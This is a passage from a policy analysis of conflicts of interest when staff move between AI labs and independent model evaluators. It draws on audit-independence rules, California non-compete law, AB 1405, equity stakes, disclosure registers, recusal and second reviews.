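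Evaluators could try to write these terms into the contracts that give them access to a lab's models. But labs have most of the bargaining power, and Kalkar and colleagues say that independent evaluation depends on the goodwill of a few companies. A single evaluator that insisted on such a clause might lose access. Labs would find it harder to refuse if all the main evaluators used the same terms. According to Brundage and colleagues, the AI Evaluator Forum already recommends minimum standards for these agreements, including disclosure of possible conflicts of interest.

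The common fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose would also help, because a lab that disqualified a strict evaluator could not choose a more lenient replacement. They suggest that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10–50 million. The fund would make evaluators less dependent on any one lab's fees, though they would still need the labs to give them access.

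### California's law on non-compete agreements

OpenAI, Anthropic and METR are all based in California, where courts won't enforce most contracts that restrict where people may work after leaving a job. In 2008, in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen*, the state's Supreme Court struck down a clause that barred a departing tax manager from doing similar work for his recent clients for 18 months. If an evaluator's employment contracts banned staff from joining labs for a year after leaving, the ban would probably be unenforceable. The contractual cooling-off periods that Charnock and colleagues suggest to protect labs' secrets could also be unenforceable.

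The state can still restrict workers by passing a law. The draft of AB 1405 in AGORA stated that its 12-month ban would apply "notwithstanding" the rules on non-compete agreements, so its drafters had seen the conflict and meant the ban to prevail. But the draft left unclear whether the ban covered a company's individual employees, because it applied to an enrolled "auditor", which could be a person or a company, and did not mention employees.

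A rule that binds the organization is easier to sustain because it leaves people free to take any job. California's 12-month limit, for example, restricts whom an auditor may assign to an audit, so someone who leaves OpenAI can join an evaluator the next day and start testing Anthropic's models. A lab's promise not to hire an evaluator's staff would be riskier, because a court might treat it as another way of restraining the workers.

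This makes the choice of penalty awkward in California. Disqualifying the evaluator is legally safer, but it gives labs a way to get rid of strict evaluators. Requiring the lab to pay for a second evaluator avoids both problems, unless the cost is so high that it amounts to a ban on hiring. Congress could also override state law, for instance through the conflict-of-interest rules that the FRONTIER bill calls for.

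### People who come from a lab, and their shares

There is a stronger case for restricting moves from labs to evaluators than moves from clients to auditors, because evaluators recruit so many of their experts from labs. The study of SEC accountants supports keeping these recruits off assessments of their former lab for longer than California's 12 months, perhaps three years for whoever leads an assessment. They could test other labs in the meantime.

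Under the subcontractor exception that Brundage and colleagues suggest, a former employee could explain how a lab's monitoring system works but would not decide whether it is good enough. But a lead auditor who doesn't know the system may have to accept that explanation. The exception is safer if another expert can check what the subcontractor says.

A waiting period doesn't remove the conflict of interest that comes from owning shares in a former employer. As Koivula and Tlaie point out, people who leave a lab often cannot cash out their equity for some time. Unvested shares, which the employee hasn't yet earned, usually lapse on departure. The harder problem is shares that people have earned but cannot sell because the company is private. If an evaluator owns $2 million of a lab's shares, a critical report that takes 5% off the lab's value would cost her $100,000, even after a year's wait.

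That is why a rule on shares, like the SEC's rule on former partners' capital, should have no time limit. Brundage and colleagues would bar only lead auditors from holding a direct stake in the lab they audit. Everyone else would disclose their shares, because excluding all shareholders might leave too few experts. The earlier draft of AB 1405 allowed no financial interest in the audited company apart from the fee, but the enacted version prohibits only interests that "would reasonably be expected to impair" independence.

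None of these rules clearly deals with shares in a rival. Someone who owns OpenAI shares could gain if Anthropic's models looked unsafe, so letting former employees test only other labs' models solves the loyalty problem but creates a financial conflict of interest. A lab could help by offering to buy the shares of people who leave, at a price set by an outside valuer, much as audit firms pay out a departing partner's capital. It would have to make the same offer to everyone who leaves, because a selective offer could be a favour.

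### How well the comparison with auditing holds

An evaluator's move to an AI lab can do harm in much the same ways as an auditor's move to a client, and some of the dangers are probably greater in AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) acknowledges that few organizations can do rigorous evaluations and that suitable experts are scarce, so many of them are likely to know each other. Labs can also offer far more money than a nonprofit or a government institute.

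Evaluators also have less settled standards to rely on when a former colleague disagrees with them. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the AI auditing firm BABL AI, says there are no hard standards for what counts as sufficient testing. Audit managers faced similar uncertainty in the goodwill experiment, where the evidence was mixed and they gave a former colleague's view far more weight than an outsider's.

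Outsiders can check some of an evaluator's work. Once a lab has released a model, other researchers can test it, and an evaluator who overlooked a dangerous ability may be embarrassed. This check is much weaker for embedded assessments, because outsiders cannot see a lab's internal systems.

The strongest objection to copying the audit rule is that evaluators are too small to absorb the losses it could cause. An audit firm that loses a client has many others, and it can replace a manager who leaves. An evaluator has only a handful of frontier labs to assess. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, and that auditors of frontier AI may be unable to stay below such a limit. An evaluator that lost one lab could lose a large part of its income and its only way to examine that lab's unreleased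 models.

This objection may weaken as the field grows. Anthropic has worked with Accenture, a large consultancy, to set up an evaluation practice. Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the United States may need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI. An organization with hundreds of staff could move people between labs much as audit firms do between clients. But big consultancies may also want to sell labs other services, which creates the kind of conflict that Arthur Andersen had at Waste Management.

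AI labs are also under less obligation to be evaluated than companies are to be audited. Illinois's yearly audits do not start until 2028. Under another new law, California will designate independent verification organizations (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026), but Kalkar and colleagues point out that the law does not require any developer to use one. Until testing is compulsory, a strict hiring rule could lead a lab to let in fewer evaluators.

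Legislators could fairly easily borrow the SEC's approach to defining which jobs count and the rule against job talks during an audit. The completed-audit test and the disqualification of the audit firm would be harder to borrow because they depend on compulsory yearly audits and a large supply of auditors, neither of which AI evaluation has yet.

### Disclosure, recusal, job talks and second reviewers

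Disclosure is the least burdensome alternative to a waiting period. Brundage and colleagues suggest public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes, which would let readers see that the person who led an assessment had recently left the lab. California's register will not do this, because auditors need only supply details such as their contact information, qualifications and procedures. A register would also miss anyone who joins a lab after the report is out, unless the evaluator updates its entries for a year or two after people leave.

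Recusal suits people who join an evaluator from a lab, since the evaluator knows about the tie from the start. It is more disruptive when only two or three of the evaluator's staff can run a particular test and one of them has to stay out of it.

A duty to report job talks covers the period before a move, when a waiting period has least effect. California forbids such talks during an audit but doesn't explicitly require people to report an approach from the lab, or their employer to review their earlier work. The American audit rules include both duties. Evaluators could adopt them now without a new law, and the non-compete rules should not prevent this, because the duties apply to people who still work for the evaluator. The duties depend on honesty, though, and are harder to follow when assessments are continuous. Someone who assesses the same lab for years has no natural end point at which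 to look for a job there, so the evaluator would have to take people off the assessment as soon as they wanted to start talks.

A second review does not depend on the first evaluator's honesty. Charnock and colleagues suggest having staff who were not embedded in the lab review the work of those who were. A second AI evaluator can often rerun the test, unlike an audit reviewer who has only the file. The Frontier Model Forum describes outside assessors repeating a lab's own tests with identical prompts and scoring, and the same method would work for tests run by an evaluator who had just left to join the lab.

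But repeating a test requires access to the same model. During the investigation at OpenAI, the evaluators could not query the model involved, so a second team with the same access would have had to rely on the same records. Contracts should therefore let evaluators test a model again after an assessment, at least for a year after anyone who worked on the assessment joins the lab.
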